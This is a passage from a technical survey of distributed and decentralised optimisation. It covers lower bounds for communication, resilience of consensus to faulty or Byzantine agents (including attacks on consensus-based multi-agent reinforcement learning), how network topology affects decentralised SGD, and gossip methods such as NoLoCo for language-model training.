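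On a path of 100 agents, 1/√γ is about 64, so MSDA uses 63 rounds. With ordinary Metropolis weights, 63 rounds leave 97% of the slowest pattern of disagreement, whereas 63 accelerated rounds leave at most 27% of any pattern. The network then behaves almost like a well-connected one, and the number of gradient steps falls to order √κ ln(1/ε). The same acceleration can be used for plain averaging, where it reduces disagreement a thousandfold in 242 rounds, compared with about 14,000 for ordinary Metropolis weights and 5,600 for Olshevsky's momentum rule. But the agents must know the eigenvalues of the network, while Olshevsky's rule requires only a bound on n.

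MSDA uses the same number of rounds in each averaging phase, whereas D-NC needs more as it becomes more accurate. Each phase of D-NC starts with new disagreement from the agents' own gradients, and this disagreement does not vanish at the optimum. In MSDA the targets account for those gradients, so the agents average their remaining disagreement about the optimum, which shrinks along with the error.

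In simulations with 100 agents on a grid and on a random network, MSDA was the fastest of the decentralised methods on least-squares and classification problems. The simulations used generated data and left out delays and machine failures. Scaman and colleagues tuned DIGing by hand because its theoretical step size made it very slow.

### What the bound leaves open

The lower bound is a worst case over networks with a given γ, and some networks allow much faster methods. In a star, 1/√γ is √n, but any message can reach any agent in two rounds. The hub can therefore collect gradients and send back the result quickly. For such centrally scheduled methods, Scaman and colleagues replace 1/√γ by the diameter, the number of links on the shortest path between the two most distant agents. These methods have the usual weaknesses of a central server.

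The condition number also matters. In the example with two agents, κ is 3, although the average objective has the same curvature everywhere and a condition number of 1. The gap between the two condition numbers can be infinite if each agent's objective is flat where another's is curved. Scaman and colleagues asked whether a decentralised method could depend on the condition number of the average instead. Haishan Ye and colleagues answered yes in 2020, up to a logarithmic factor in the communication.

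MSDA's other drawback is that finding a point with a given slope can itself be a hard optimisation problem. *Optimal and Practical Algorithms for Smooth and Strongly Convex Decentralized Optimization* (2020) removed this drawback with algorithms that reach the same bounds using ordinary gradients. *Accelerated Primal-Dual Algorithms for Distributed Smooth Convex Optimization over Networks* (2019) found the same balance for smooth objectives without strong convexity. In the worst case, the best number of communication rounds per gradient is about one over the square root of the eigenvalue ratio.

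For non-smooth objectives the network matters less than the distributed subgradient method suggests. *Optimal Algorithms for Non-Smooth Distributed Optimization in Networks* (2018) gives a lower bound on the time of order

(RL/ε) τ/√γ + (RL/ε)²,

where L here bounds the subgradients and R is the radius of the region that contains the solution. The network affects only the first term, which grows more slowly as ε shrinks. With RL/ε = 100 on the path of 100 agents, the bound corresponds to roughly 6,400 rounds and 10,000 subgradients, ignoring constants. The guarantee for the tuned distributed subgradient method, of order 1/(ε²(1 − λ)), comes to about 40 million steps.

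Results from 2025 and 2026 extend these limits to new settings without overturning them. *Near-Optimal Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization over Networks* (2026) presents a method for noisy gradients whose error has one part from the noise and one from the network. The noise part is of order 1/√N for N gradient samples in total, which would be unavoidable even with unlimited communication. The network part is also optimal up to logarithmic factors, even on paths, among methods that only combine gradients linearly. The proof again relies on information having to travel back and forth between distant blocks of agents.

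That device fails if all agents have the same objective, because each agent then has the whole problem. *Optimality in Decentralized Optimization under Bandwidth Constraints* (2026) proves a lower bound for this case using a different construction, which also led to a method, Grace SGD, that matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. The bound covers methods that take several local steps between messages, as well as methods that use some, but not all, forms of message compression.

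Liyuan Liang and colleagues showed in 2025 that speed on one-way networks depends on both the spectral gap and how unevenly influence is spread among the agents. The same imbalance increases the constant in subgradient-push. They proved a lower bound in terms of the spectral gap and the imbalance for noisy, non-convex problems, and nearly matched it by adding several rounds of averaging per gradient step to Push-DIGing.

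## What faulty or dishonest agents can do, 2013 to 2026

### One agent that never updates

The results so far assume that every agent follows the rules. Suppose instead that agent 1 on the path of four ignores its neighbour and keeps sending 8. The other three start at 0 and average with lazy Metropolis weights as before.

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
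| 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.63 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 8 | 5.36 | 3.28 | 2.14 |
| 50 | 8 | 7.66 | 7.38 | 7.23 |
| 100 | 8 | 7.97 | 7.95 | 7.94 |

If agent 1 had averaged too, all four would have agreed on 2. To see why the others approach 8, let e_i(k) = 8 − x_i(k) be agent i's distance from 8. The weights in each row sum to one, so every agent except agent 1 has

e_i(k+1) = Σ_j w_ij e_j(k),

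while agent 1's distance is always 0. Each new distance is a weighted average of old ones, so the largest distance cannot grow. After three steps, agent 1's value has a weight of at least 1/64 in every other agent's value. The largest distance therefore shrinks by at least a 64th every three steps and tends to zero. (The actual long-run rate is about 5% per step.) The stationary distribution gives the same answer. Row 1 of W is now (1, 0, 0, 0), so agent 1 has all the influence on the outcome.

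A jammed sensor that keeps sending the same value can draw the other agents to that value as easily as an attacker can, even if those agents have objectives of their own. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, prove that this happens under the distributed subgradient method with shrinking steps when one constant agent can reach all the others. As the steps shrink, the other agents' objectives influence their values less, while the constant agent's influence does not fade.

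### Discarding extreme values

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a defence for which agents need to know nothing about the network beyond their own neighbours. All agents use the same number F, an upper bound on how many faulty neighbours an honest agent has. At each step, an honest agent does the following:

1. It sorts the values it receives.
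2. Of the values above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. Of the values below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It takes a weighted average of its own value and the remaining ones.

Under this rule, the honest agents' values stay within the range of their own starting values on any network. An agent has at most F faulty neighbours, and only they can send a value above every honest one, so the agent discards all such values. The same holds for values below every honest one.

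Agents can stay in the range without ever agreeing. If four honest agents on a path hold 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order, and use F = 1, their values never change. Each middle agent discards one neighbour's value because it is higher than its own and the other's because it is lower, and each end agent discards the only value it receives.

Filtering can also bias the result when the agents do agree. Suppose four agents can all communicate with one another. Three are honest and hold 0, 1 and 2, and the fourth always sends 8. With F = 1 and equal weights on the values they keep, the honest agents all discard the 8, but those holding 1 and 2 also discard the honest 0, so the three end up at 1.5 instead of their average of 1. If the faulty agent always sends 0 instead, they end up at about 0.42. The faulty agent cannot take them outside the range from 0 to 2, but it can influence where within it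 they agree.

The protection depends on F being large enough. If two agents in a complete network always send 8 and the honest agents use F = 1, each honest agent discards one 8 but includes the other in its average, so the whole group again approaches 8.

### Why connectivity is not enough

Engineers usually measure a network's resilience by its connectivity, the smallest number of agents whose removal would split it. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight agents in two groups of four, where each agent communicates with everyone in its own group and two members of the other. The connectivity is 5. In general, a connectivity of 2F + 1 is enough to tolerate F faulty agents that broadcast their values, provided the honest agents know enough about the network to compare messages from independent routes. This network could therefore tolerate two faulty agents.

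Filtering fails on this network even if all eight agents are honest. Suppose one group starts at 0, the other starts at 1, and F is 2. Each agent receives exactly two values from the other group and discards both as extreme. The groups stay at 0 and 1 because no single agent has enough links to the other group, even though there are many links between the groups overall.

LeBlanc and colleagues therefore use a different property, r-robustness. A graph is r-robust if, for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with at least r neighbours outside that group. The network of eight is not 3-robust, because each agent has only two neighbours outside its own group.

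If no honest agent has more than F faulty neighbours, filtering works on every (2F + 1)-robust network. This holds even if the faulty agents are Byzantine, meaning they can behave in any way and send different values to different neighbours. While the honest agents disagree, either the group of agents with the highest values or the group with the lowest has an honest member with at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside the group. At most F of these neighbours are faulty, and the member discards at most F of the values on their side of its own value. It therefore uses at least one honest value from outside the group and moves towards it. Filtering fails on some 2F-robust networks.

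A weaker condition is necessary and sufficient if the whole network has at most F faulty agents and each of them sends the same value to all its neighbours. For any two non-overlapping groups of agents, either every member of one group must have at least F + 1 neighbours outside that group, or at least F + 1 agents across the two groups must each have that many neighbours outside their own group. At least one of the agents with enough outside neighbours is then honest.

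Both conditions require many links. Four agents need five of the six possible links to tolerate one faulty agent that broadcasts its value, and no path or ring of four or more agents is enough. A (2F + 1)-robust network has at least 4F + 1 agents, each with at least 2F + 1 neighbours. For F = 10, that is at least 41 agents with at least 21 neighbours each. Expanders with five neighbours per agent average quickly, but they cannot be (2F + 1)-robust for F above 2.

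Designers can build robust networks one agent at a time, since an r-robust network stays r-robust if each new agent receives values from any r existing ones. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) shows how to achieve the highest possible robustness with the fewest links. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) reduces the required connectivity by having agents relay values over several links. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024) replaces r-robustness, which is a condition on groups of agents, with a condition on algebraic connectivity. The standard limit for a fully connected network is that fewer than a third of the agents may be faulty, and the paper extends this limit to sparse networks by comparing the weight of the faulty agents with the algebraic connectivity.

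### Optimisation with false objectives

In distributed optimisation, an adversary can do harm without breaking the algorithm's rules. In the earlier example with squared objectives and the numbers 8, 0, 0 and 0, the optimum is 2. If agent 1 follows the algorithm but uses 20 instead of 8, the agents find 5. Nobody can detect the lie, because an honest agent holding 20 would behave the same way.

Sundaram and Gharesifard generalise this. If an algorithm always finds the exact optimum for convex objectives with bounded slopes when all agents are honest, a single adversary can lead all the agents to any value it chooses and remain undetected. One can avoid this by assuming more about the objectives. In the extreme case where they all have the same minimiser, each agent can find it alone.

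Their own method guarantees less than the exact optimum. Each agent filters its neighbours' values, averages the rest and takes a subgradient step. If the network meets either of the robustness conditions and the step sizes shrink to zero but have an infinite sum, the honest agents come to agree, and their common value ends up between the smallest and the largest minimiser of their own objectives. This guarantee is useful if those minimisers are close together, but it excludes very little if they are far apart, such as 0 and 1,000.

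The common value may never settle. In one example, five agents can all communicate with one another. Three honest agents have the objective x², a fourth honest agent has (x − 9)², and the fifth is malicious. The fifth agent first copies the three, who then discard the fourth agent's value as too high, and all the honest agents drift towards 0. It then sends a value above the fourth agent's, so the three discard the malicious value and use the fourth agent's, and the group moves up towards a compromise. By alternating between these tactics, the malicious agent keeps the honest agents moving back and forth forever, even though they agree with one another throughout.

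Sundaram and Gharesifard also show that resilience can reduce accuracy even when no agent is faulty. Suppose 75 agents can all communicate with one another and have the objective x². Another 25 agents have the objective (x − 8)², and each is linked to three of the 75, with no neighbour shared between any two of the 25. The network is 3-robust, so filtering with F = 1 leads to agreement. If every agent is honest, the optimum is 2.

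But each of the 75 has only one neighbour among the 25, so all 25 could be faulty without violating the assumption that F = 1. They might have the objective x² and only pretend to prefer 8. In that case every honest minimiser is 0, so the guarantee requires the answer 0. The 75 receive the same messages either way, so they must also answer 0 when the 25 are honest. This loss affects any algorithm that guarantees agreement within the range of honest minimisers, with or without filtering. It is smaller in a complete network, where the assumption allows only F faulty agents in total.

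### Taking over a team of learners

An agent that doubles its rewards gets twice its fair weight in a consensus-based actor-critic method. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, showed that an agent can get all the weight by skipping the averaging step. They attacked the 2018 algorithm in which agents share state values and a reward model. Their adversary learns a critic and a reward model from its own rewards and sends both to its neighbours, but ignores what they send back.

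For a fixed policy, the adversary's parameters converge as it learns, and the other agents' parameters converge to the same limit. Every agent's critic then estimates the adversary's future rewards, and every actor uses that estimate to improve its policy. In the earlier example with two joint actions, agent 1 could make the whole team prefer the joint action with rewards of 8, 0, 0 and 0 to the one that gives every agent 3. The proof covers linear function approximation and a single adversary.

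Figura and colleagues tested the attack with neural networks. Five agents on a six-by-six grid each had to reach their own target, with penalties for distance from it and for collisions. After 200 training episodes without an adversary, all five had learned near-optimal policies. When one agent was an adversary, it learned a near-optimal policy but the other four did poorly. The adversary's reward depended on the other agents only through collisions, so the critics it spread gave them almost no incentive to approach their own targets.

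### Filtering what the critics learned

Agents can filter critics by trimming each parameter separately, but *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can fail. In its example, three honest agents learn the reward model λ_1 + λ_2 s, where the state s is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in state 0 and −3, −2 and −1 in state 1, so the correct average rewards are 2 and −2. A faulty agent always sends λ_1 = 5 and λ_2 = −10.

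For each parameter, the honest agents discard the highest and the lowest value. For λ_1 they drop the 5 and the lowest honest value, which pushes λ_1 up, and for λ_2 they drop the −10 and the highest honest value, which pushes λ_2 down. With small steps, the estimate for state 0 settles at about 3.5, which is higher than any honest agent's reward.

The alternative relies on linear critics sharing the same features, so in any step all honest agents change their parameters in the same direction, but by different amounts. Each agent therefore converts a neighbour's message into a single number, an estimate of the TD error behind the neighbour's latest update. It filters these estimates and applies their average to its own critic. It treats the reward model in the same way. An adversary can then influence the size of an update but not its direction.

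The guarantee requires at most F faulty agents and a (2F + 1)-robust network. The honest agents' critics converge to agreement near the values they would learn from the honest agents' average reward. If the adversaries' policies also converge, the honest policies end up near a local optimum for the honest team. The distance depends on how much the honest agents' rewards differ, because filtering gives some rewards more weight than others. If the rewards are identical, the critics converge exactly, but each agent could then have learned the team's values from its own rewards.

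Figura and colleagues also tested a neural-network version, which their theorems do not cover, on a similar task with five agents. Each test had at most one adversary, which either learned only from its own rewards, sent constant parameters, or trained its shared critic to minimise the other agents' returns. Without filtering, the cooperative agents did poorly against all three types. With F = 1, they learned near-optimal policies, and when there was no adversary they did almost as well with filtering as without it. These results are averages over five runs and give little evidence about larger groups or several adversaries working together.

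### Exact learning over unreliable links

Two papers from 2026 recover the exact solution by assuming that the agents are honest and only the links are unreliable. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* covers QD-learning, and Lee and Panagou's *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* covers actor-critic methods. In Lee and Panagou's model, an attacker can alter or drop up to F messages per step across the whole network.

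Each agent sends its parameters to its neighbours and then forwards everything it receives. Another agent may get several copies of the same message, one directly and others through shared neighbours. If two agents have at least r such routes between them, at least r − F copies arrive intact. The receiver accepts a message only if at least r − F copies are identical. If r is greater than 2F, the attacker cannot produce that many matching forgeries.

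For example, four agents that can all communicate with one another have three routes between each pair. With F = 1, an agent accepts any version of a message that arrives at least twice, so one altered message per step has no effect.

The pairs of agents with at least r routes between them must connect the whole network, and every other pair must have at most r − 2F − 1 routes. Without the second condition, an attacker could cause one agent to accept another's messages but not the reverse, and the weights would no longer be doubly stochastic. When both conditions hold, the agents average as if there were no attack. Lee and Panagou prove that, with linear function approximation, the agents' parameters then converge with probability one to the same limits as without an attack.

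Checking these conditions also takes only polynomial time, whereas checking r-robustness is coNP-complete, so no efficient general method for it is likely. However, an agent with d neighbours sends d + 1 times as many messages as before.

This defence does nothing against a dishonest agent. If agent 1 always sends 8, all copies of its message are identical, and its neighbours accept them.

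## Whether topology matters when training neural networks, 2017 to 2026

### Decentralised stochastic gradient descent

A company that trains a neural network on its own machines has little reason to expect them to deliberately send false values, and its main concern is speed. In 2017 Xiangru Lian and colleagues proposed training with a form of the distributed subgradient method known as decentralised stochastic gradient descent (decentralised SGD). Each agent has a copy of the neural network, and the agents average all the parameters of their copies. Each agent computes its gradient from a minibatch, a small random sample of its data, which takes little computation but makes the gradient noisy.

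The usual alternative is to average exactly at every iteration. Either a central parameter server collects the gradients, or the machines run a ring all-reduce, in which they cut the gradients into pieces and pass them around a ring in 2(n − 1) stages, where n is the number of machines. In a ring all-reduce, each machine sends about two models' worth of data, no more than if it sent its whole model to two neighbours. However, the stages must run one after another, 30 of them for 16 machines, and one slow machine delays all the others.

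Lian and colleagues proved that, after an initial period, decentralised SGD makes as much progress per iteration as exact averaging does. The speed-up from using n agents comes from averaging n independent samples of the noise. A bound listed by Fainman and Vlaski (2025), in *On the Convergence of Decentralized Stochastic Gradient-Tracking with Finite-Time Consensus*, helps to explain why the network drops out. For strongly convex objectives and a constant step size α, the error settles at the order of

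ασ²/n + α²λ²σ²/(1 − λ) + α²λ²ζ²/(1 − λ)²,

where σ² measures the gradient noise and ζ² measures how far the agents' own optima are from the common one. Only the last two terms depend on the network. Halving α halves the first term but quarters the other two, so with small enough steps the noise dominates.

However, the guarantee takes effect only after many iterations. According to *Decentralized gradient methods* (Neglia, Xu and colleagues, 2020), Lian's result needs on the order of n⁵/(1 − λ)² iterations, and a later result for strongly convex objectives needs n/(1 − λ)². On a ring of 16 agents with all weights equal to 1/3, these formulas give about 400 million and 6,200 iterations, ignoring constants.

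From the start, topology seemed not to matter in practice. Lian and colleagues trained ResNets, a common type of image-recognition network, on the CIFAR-10 image dataset with up to about a hundred agents. The training losses on a ring and on a complete graph almost overlapped, and the ring took less time. Other groups found the same. Yet under the best general guarantee for the distributed subgradient method, which includes the factor 1/(1 − λ), a ring of 100 agents could need up to 760 times as many iterations as exact averaging.

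### Why similar data weaken the effect of the network

Neglia and colleagues traced the discrepancy to three pessimistic assumptions in the older proof.

The proof bounds disagreement by the size of the agents' gradients, although only differences between the gradients make the agents disagree. If four agents compute gradients of 11, 9, 10 and 10, the squared gradients add up to 402, but the squared deviations from their mean add up to 2. When an operator distributes the data at random, each agent has a representative sample, and large minibatches make the gradients nearly equal.

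Small minibatches make the agents' gradients differ more, but much of the difference is noise. The harm from existing disagreement between agents is proportional to the gradients they compute next. The fresh noise in those gradients is independent of the disagreement, so on average only the gradients' expected values affect the harm.

The older proof also assumes that all disagreement follows the slowest-fading pattern. If the gradient differences on the four-agent path are spread evenly over its three disagreement patterns, the network term in the refined bound is about two thirds of its value under that assumption.

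Neglia and colleagues then compared a ring with a complete graph on three tasks: linear regression on medical scans, a small network on MNIST handwritten digits, and a ResNet with 11 million parameters on CIFAR-10. They recorded the iteration at which the gap between the two training losses reached 10% of the total reduction in loss. "Never" in the table means the gap did not reach 10% during the run, which lasted 1,040 to 1,200 iterations.

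| Task | Agents | Minibatch | Older bound | Refined bound | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical scans | 100 | 128 | 1 | never | never |
| MNIST | 16 | 500 | 1 | 260 | never |
| MNIST | 64 | 128 | 1 | 24 | never |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 128 | 1 | 20 | never |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 500 | 1 | 250 | never |
| MNIST, one digit per agent | 10 | 500 | 1 | 7 | 100 |

The ring fell clearly behind only in the last row, where each of ten agents had all the pictures of a single digit, so their gradients differed about as much as gradients can. The refined bound is closer to the measurements than the older one but still predicts a visible effect much too early. Its proof also assumes convex objectives, which neither neural network has.

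Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis had shown that waiting only for neighbours saves time when messages are delayed. It also helps when messages are instantaneous but machines are sometimes slow. Suppose each machine has a 5% chance of being slow at any iteration. With 16 machines on a complete graph, at least one is slow in 56% of iterations, and all the others wait for it. On a ring, each machine depends only on itself and two neighbours, and at least one of those three is slow in 14% of iterations, although delays also spread along the ring over later iterations. Neglia and colleagues simulated 16 machines training on MNIST, using computation times recorded on a real cluster and no communication delay, and the ring finished first.

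### When the effect of the network never fades

Olshevsky (2020), in *Asymptotic Network Independence and Step-Size for a Distributed Subgradient Method*, examined the same question for convex objectives without gradient noise. The answer depends on how fast the step size shrinks. With step sizes 1/t^β, the excess of the objective over its minimum after t steps is at most of the order of

(D² + S L²/(1 − λ)) / A,

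where D is the diameter of the region the agents search and L bounds the subgradients. A is the sum of the step sizes from step t/2 to step t, and S is the sum of their squares over the same period.

For β = 3/4, S is about 0.83/√t and tends to zero, so the network term becomes negligible next to D² and the bound approaches the one for a central machine with the same step sizes. The same holds for any β between 1/2 and 1. For β = 1/2, the squares are 1/k and their sum from t/2 to t stays at about 0.69 as t grows, so the network term never becomes negligible.

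Olshevsky constructed an example in which this happens. Two groups of n agents each form a complete graph, and each agent is also linked to its counterpart in the other group. The first group's objective has a steep kink at 0, which keeps its members there, and 0 is also the overall optimum. Members of the second group have the objective |x − 1|/2, whose slope pushes them up by α/2 at each step. With lazy Metropolis weights, the link to the first group pulls them back by a fraction 1/(2n) of their distance from 0. The two effects balance at a distance of about nα from 0.

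With a step size of 1/√t and 100 agents in each group, that distance is about 100/√t. A central machine's error also falls as 1/√t, so the network's error stays about a hundred times larger. With a step size of 1/t^(3/4), the distance is about 100/t^(3/4), while the central machine's guaranteed error bound falls only as 1/t^(1/4). The network no longer matters after roughly 10,000 steps, when the distance falls below that bound.

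Network independence does not make the slower schedule better in absolute terms. On a path of 100 agents, 1/(1 − λ) is about 4,050. Ignoring constants, if L and D are both 1, the method with β = 3/4 becomes independent of the network after about 16 million steps, with a guaranteed error of 0.016. A constant step size tuned to the network and the number of steps gives the same guarantee for that number of steps and a better one for any other, but the agents must know the spectral gap to tune it.

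In a simulation with ten agents on a path, Olshevsky found that shrinking the step size faster, by increasing β, can also help in practice. A central machine needed more iterations as β increased. The distributed method needed the most iterations when β was slightly above 1/2, and fewer as β increased further. Each result was an average over 10,000 runs of one type of regression problem. Olshevsky notes that the pattern does not hold for all problems.

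These results are compatible with the experiments on neural networks. In Olshevsky's example, the two groups have different objectives, no noise masks their disagreement, and the disagreement lies entirely along the slowest-fading pattern. The older bound is realistic under exactly these conditions. Randomly shuffling the data removes the persistent differences, and gradient noise often outweighs what remains. Where the data differ, gradient tracking can remove the ζ² term from the error.

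### Data at hubs and at the edge

The network can also affect what the agents learn, because plain averaging gives each agent influence in proportion to its number of neighbours plus one. In *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning*, Palmieri, Valerio and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects agents with different data. They first gave 30 agents the same mix of MNIST digits, and the learning curves were nearly identical on a complete graph, a ring, a random graph with four links per agent, and two graphs with uneven degrees.

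They then gave every agent pictures of the digit 0 and only one agent pictures of the digit 1. Suppose this agent has a share π of the total influence and half its pictures show a 1. If the gradients for the two digits are about equally large and the agents' gradients for 0 point the same way, the 1s contribute

(π/2) / (1 − π/2)

times as much to the common model as the 0s. In a network of 30 agents with 56 links, a hub with 18 neighbours has an influence of 0.134, and an agent with two neighbours has 0.021. The ratio is then 7.2% if the hub has the 1s and 1.1% if the other agent has them. With equal influence for all 30 agents, it would be 1.7%. The same group had found in earlier experiments that information held by hubs spreads better than information held at the edge, and the formula offers an explanation.

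Rare information also counts for less in a larger network. On complete graphs, 100 agents learned the digit 1 more slowly than 30 did, and the curves nearly matched when Palmieri and colleagues stretched the smaller network's time axis by 3.4, the ratio the formula predicts. A central server that weighted all agents equally would learn the digit just as slowly, because averaging on a complete graph is exact. Doubly stochastic weights would remove the hub's advantage but not this dilution. The experiments used single networks and one simple set of pictures, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how large the effect is elsewhere.

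### Exact averages in a few steps

An operator who can choose the links can also change them at every step. Suppose eight agents sit in a circle. Each agent averages its value with that of the agent one place along at the first step, two places along at the second, and four places along at the third. After the third step, all eight hold the exact average of the starting values.

After the first step, agent 1 has the average of the starting values of agents 1 and 2, and agent 3 has the average for agents 3 and 4. At the second step, agent 1 averages these two values to get the average for agents 1 to 4, while agent 5 gets the average for agents 5 to 8 in the same way. At the third step, agent 1 averages these two results and has the average for all eight agents. The same holds for every other agent on the circle, because each distance from 0 to 7 can be made in exactly one way by adding the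 numbers 1, 2 and 4, each used at most once. Each starting value therefore reaches each agent by exactly one route, with a weight of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

If agent 1 starts with 8 and the others with 0, the process looks like this:

| Step | Partner | Agents 1 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 place along | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 |
| 2 | 2 places along | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2 |
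| 3 | 4 places along | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The three-step schedule reaches the exact average across eight nodes with 24 messages. A fixed ring of eight nodes with lazy Metropolis weights needs 44 steps and 704 messages to reduce disagreement a thousandfold, and it never reaches the exact average. This difference would not be visible in the spectral gaps of the individual steps, because the network is disconnected at the second and third steps and the gap there is zero.

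The schedule does not average exactly if the number of agents is not a power of two. With six agents, the route of seven places ends at the same agent as the route of one place, and the route of six places returns to the start. Each agent therefore gives a weight of 1/4 each to its own starting value and the next agent's, and 1/8 to each of the other four. One round of three steps can leave up to 22% of the disagreement.

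Fixed graphs also have sequences of averaging steps that reach the exact average, with a number of steps between the diameter and twice the radius (the smallest distance within which some agent can reach all the others). On a path of four agents, each step's link weight can be set to cancel one of the three patterns of disagreement. Link weights of 0.5, 0.293 and 1.707 in successive steps take the values (8, 0, 0, 0) to (4, 4, 0, 0), then about (4, 2.83, 1.17, 0), and finally (2, 2, 2, 2). The last step requires negative self-weights and greatly magnifies any error in the pattern that the second step cancelled.

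For most graphs, only approximate sequences are available. Fainman and Vlaski (2025), in *Decentralized Learning with Approximate Finite-Time Consensus*, measure the quality of a sequence by ε, the largest fraction of the disagreement that can remain after all τ steps. The agents run gradient tracking and use the next matrix in the sequence at each gradient step, so communication per iteration does not increase. Because they keep moving while they average, even an exact sequence does not bring them into full agreement. The bound on the additional error is proportional to

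α²τ² / (1 − ε)².

A long exact sequence can therefore be worse than a short approximate one. The factor τ²/(1 − ε)² is 225 for a 15-step exact sequence, but 178 for a four-step sequence that leaves 70% of the disagreement.

In Fainman and Vlaski's simulations, 16 agents on a path solved a classification problem using a 15-step sequence, and the final error grew with ε. On other graphs with 16 agents, longer exact sequences slowed convergence, and a sequence too short to be exact could work better. On a graph with no known exact formula, a four-step sequence with ε = 0.7 clearly outperformed the best fixed weights from Xiao and Boyd's method. These were small convex problems. For deep networks, Bicheng Ying and colleagues reported in 2021 that schedules like the one for eight agents reduce communication without slowing decentralised SGD with momentum.

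### Choosing links when bandwidth is limited

Adding links to a network speeds up averaging, but the links share the same bandwidth. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Bandwidth-Aware Network Topology Optimization for Decentralized Learning*, limited the number of links and searched for the links and weights that give the fastest averaging. Their search adds a yes-or-no choice about each link to Xiao and Boyd's semidefinite program. These choices make the problem much harder to solve, so their algorithm finds good networks but not necessarily the best.

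They tested the networks with 16 agents training a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Each iteration took 15.2 milliseconds of computation, plus 5.0 milliseconds of communication for each link an agent had. They measured these times on real hardware and used them to calculate how long each training run would take to reach 84% accuracy. The number of epochs, or passes through the data, can be calculated from their figures.

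| Network | Links per agent | Milliseconds per iteration | Seconds to 84% | Epochs, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 25 | 230 | 93 |
| Optimised, 16 links | 2 | 25 | 165 | 67 |
| 2-D torus | 4 | 35 | 190 | 55 |
| Exponential graph | 4 | 35 | 135 | 39 |
| Optimised, 32 links | 4 | 35 | 110 | 32 |

On the exponential graph, each agent sends to the agents 1, 2, 4 and 8 places along at every step. With 54 links, the optimised network took 146 seconds, because the extra communication outweighed the faster averaging. A connected network with 16 agents, 16 links and at most two links per agent can only be a ring, so the improvement from 230 to 165 seconds must come from better weights or from chance.

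Although the agents had similar data, the ring needed almost three times as many epochs as the best network, which qualifies the finding of Neglia and colleagues. They compared training losses over about 1,000 iterations, while the ring here took about 9,100 to reach its target. Shen and colleagues also used minibatches of only 32 pictures, which makes the gradients noisier. The 84% target is also close to the highest accuracy that all the networks could reach, and at that level a small gain in accuracy can take many epochs. The network may therefore have little effect during most of a training run and still delay the end of it.

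Unequal bandwidth makes the choice of links more important. When half the machines had a third of the bandwidth, the exponential graph needed 287 seconds and the best optimised network 182. In a server with eight processors, where ten of the exponential graph's links shared a single physical connection, that graph went from one of the best choices to the worst. It needed 754 seconds, compared with 484 for a ring and 267 for the best optimised network.

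### Gossip in language-model training

Language models are so large that averaging at every iteration requires very fast connections. DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces the traffic by letting each replica, or copy of the model, train alone for many steps before all replicas average their progress. But the averaging still involves everyone at once. Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues (2025), in *NoLoCo*, replaced it with gossip between random pairs. In NoLoCo, a round goes as follows:

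1. Each replica trains on its own data for 50 steps.
2. The replicas form new random pairs and exchange their progress and the parameters they had at the start of the round.
3. Each replica adds the pair's average progress to its starting parameters, together with momentum from earlier rounds.
4. It also moves towards the average of the pair's starting parameters, which keeps the replicas from drifting apart.

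Large models are often split into stages on different machines. In that case, NoLoCo also sends data through randomly chosen copies of each stage, which mixes information further.

Kolehmainen and colleagues trained models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 6.8 billion parameters, using 4 to 16 replicas. They compared NoLoCo with DiLoCo, whose replicas averaged every 100 steps, and with fully synchronised training. The table shows some results on C4, a collection of web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

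| Parameters | Replicas | Synchronised | DiLoCo | NoLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4 | 29.1 | 32.1 | 31.3 |
| 125 million | 16 | 29.1 | 39.1 | 37.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 8 | 18.8 | 21.8 | 21.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 16 | 18.8 | 23.2 | 23.4 |
| 6.8 billion | 16 | 15.7 | 17.3 | 16.6 |

NoLoCo had a lower perplexity than DiLoCo in six of eight settings on C4 and in all eight on a collection of Reddit posts. Kolehmainen and colleagues suggest that small differences between replicas help prevent overfitting. A simpler possibility is that NoLoCo's replicas exchanged information twice as often. Both methods did worse than synchronised training. With 16 replicas, NoLoCo's loss was 0.26 higher than that of synchronised training for the smallest model and 0.06 higher for the largest. The gap shrank with model size and generally grew with the number of replicas.

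NoLoCo's speed advantage is larger on slower connections. With 32 processors, the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 100 Mb/s links, an average training step took 15 seconds with NoLoCo, 62 with DiLoCo and 5,368 with synchronised training. At 100 Gb/s, a speed typical of data centres, NoLoCo took 1.64 seconds and DiLoCo 1.70. Both methods averaged every 100 steps in this test. If NoLoCo averaged every 50 steps, as it did in the tests of perplexity, its advantage on the slow links would fall from a factor of four to about two.

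The disagreement between replicas was almost proportional to the learning rate, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, much as the theory of the distributed subgradient method predicts. Reducing the learning rate towards the end of training therefore brought the replicas together. The convergence proof shows that the replicas end up close to the optimum, but only for a quadratic objective.

### Chosen networks and given ones

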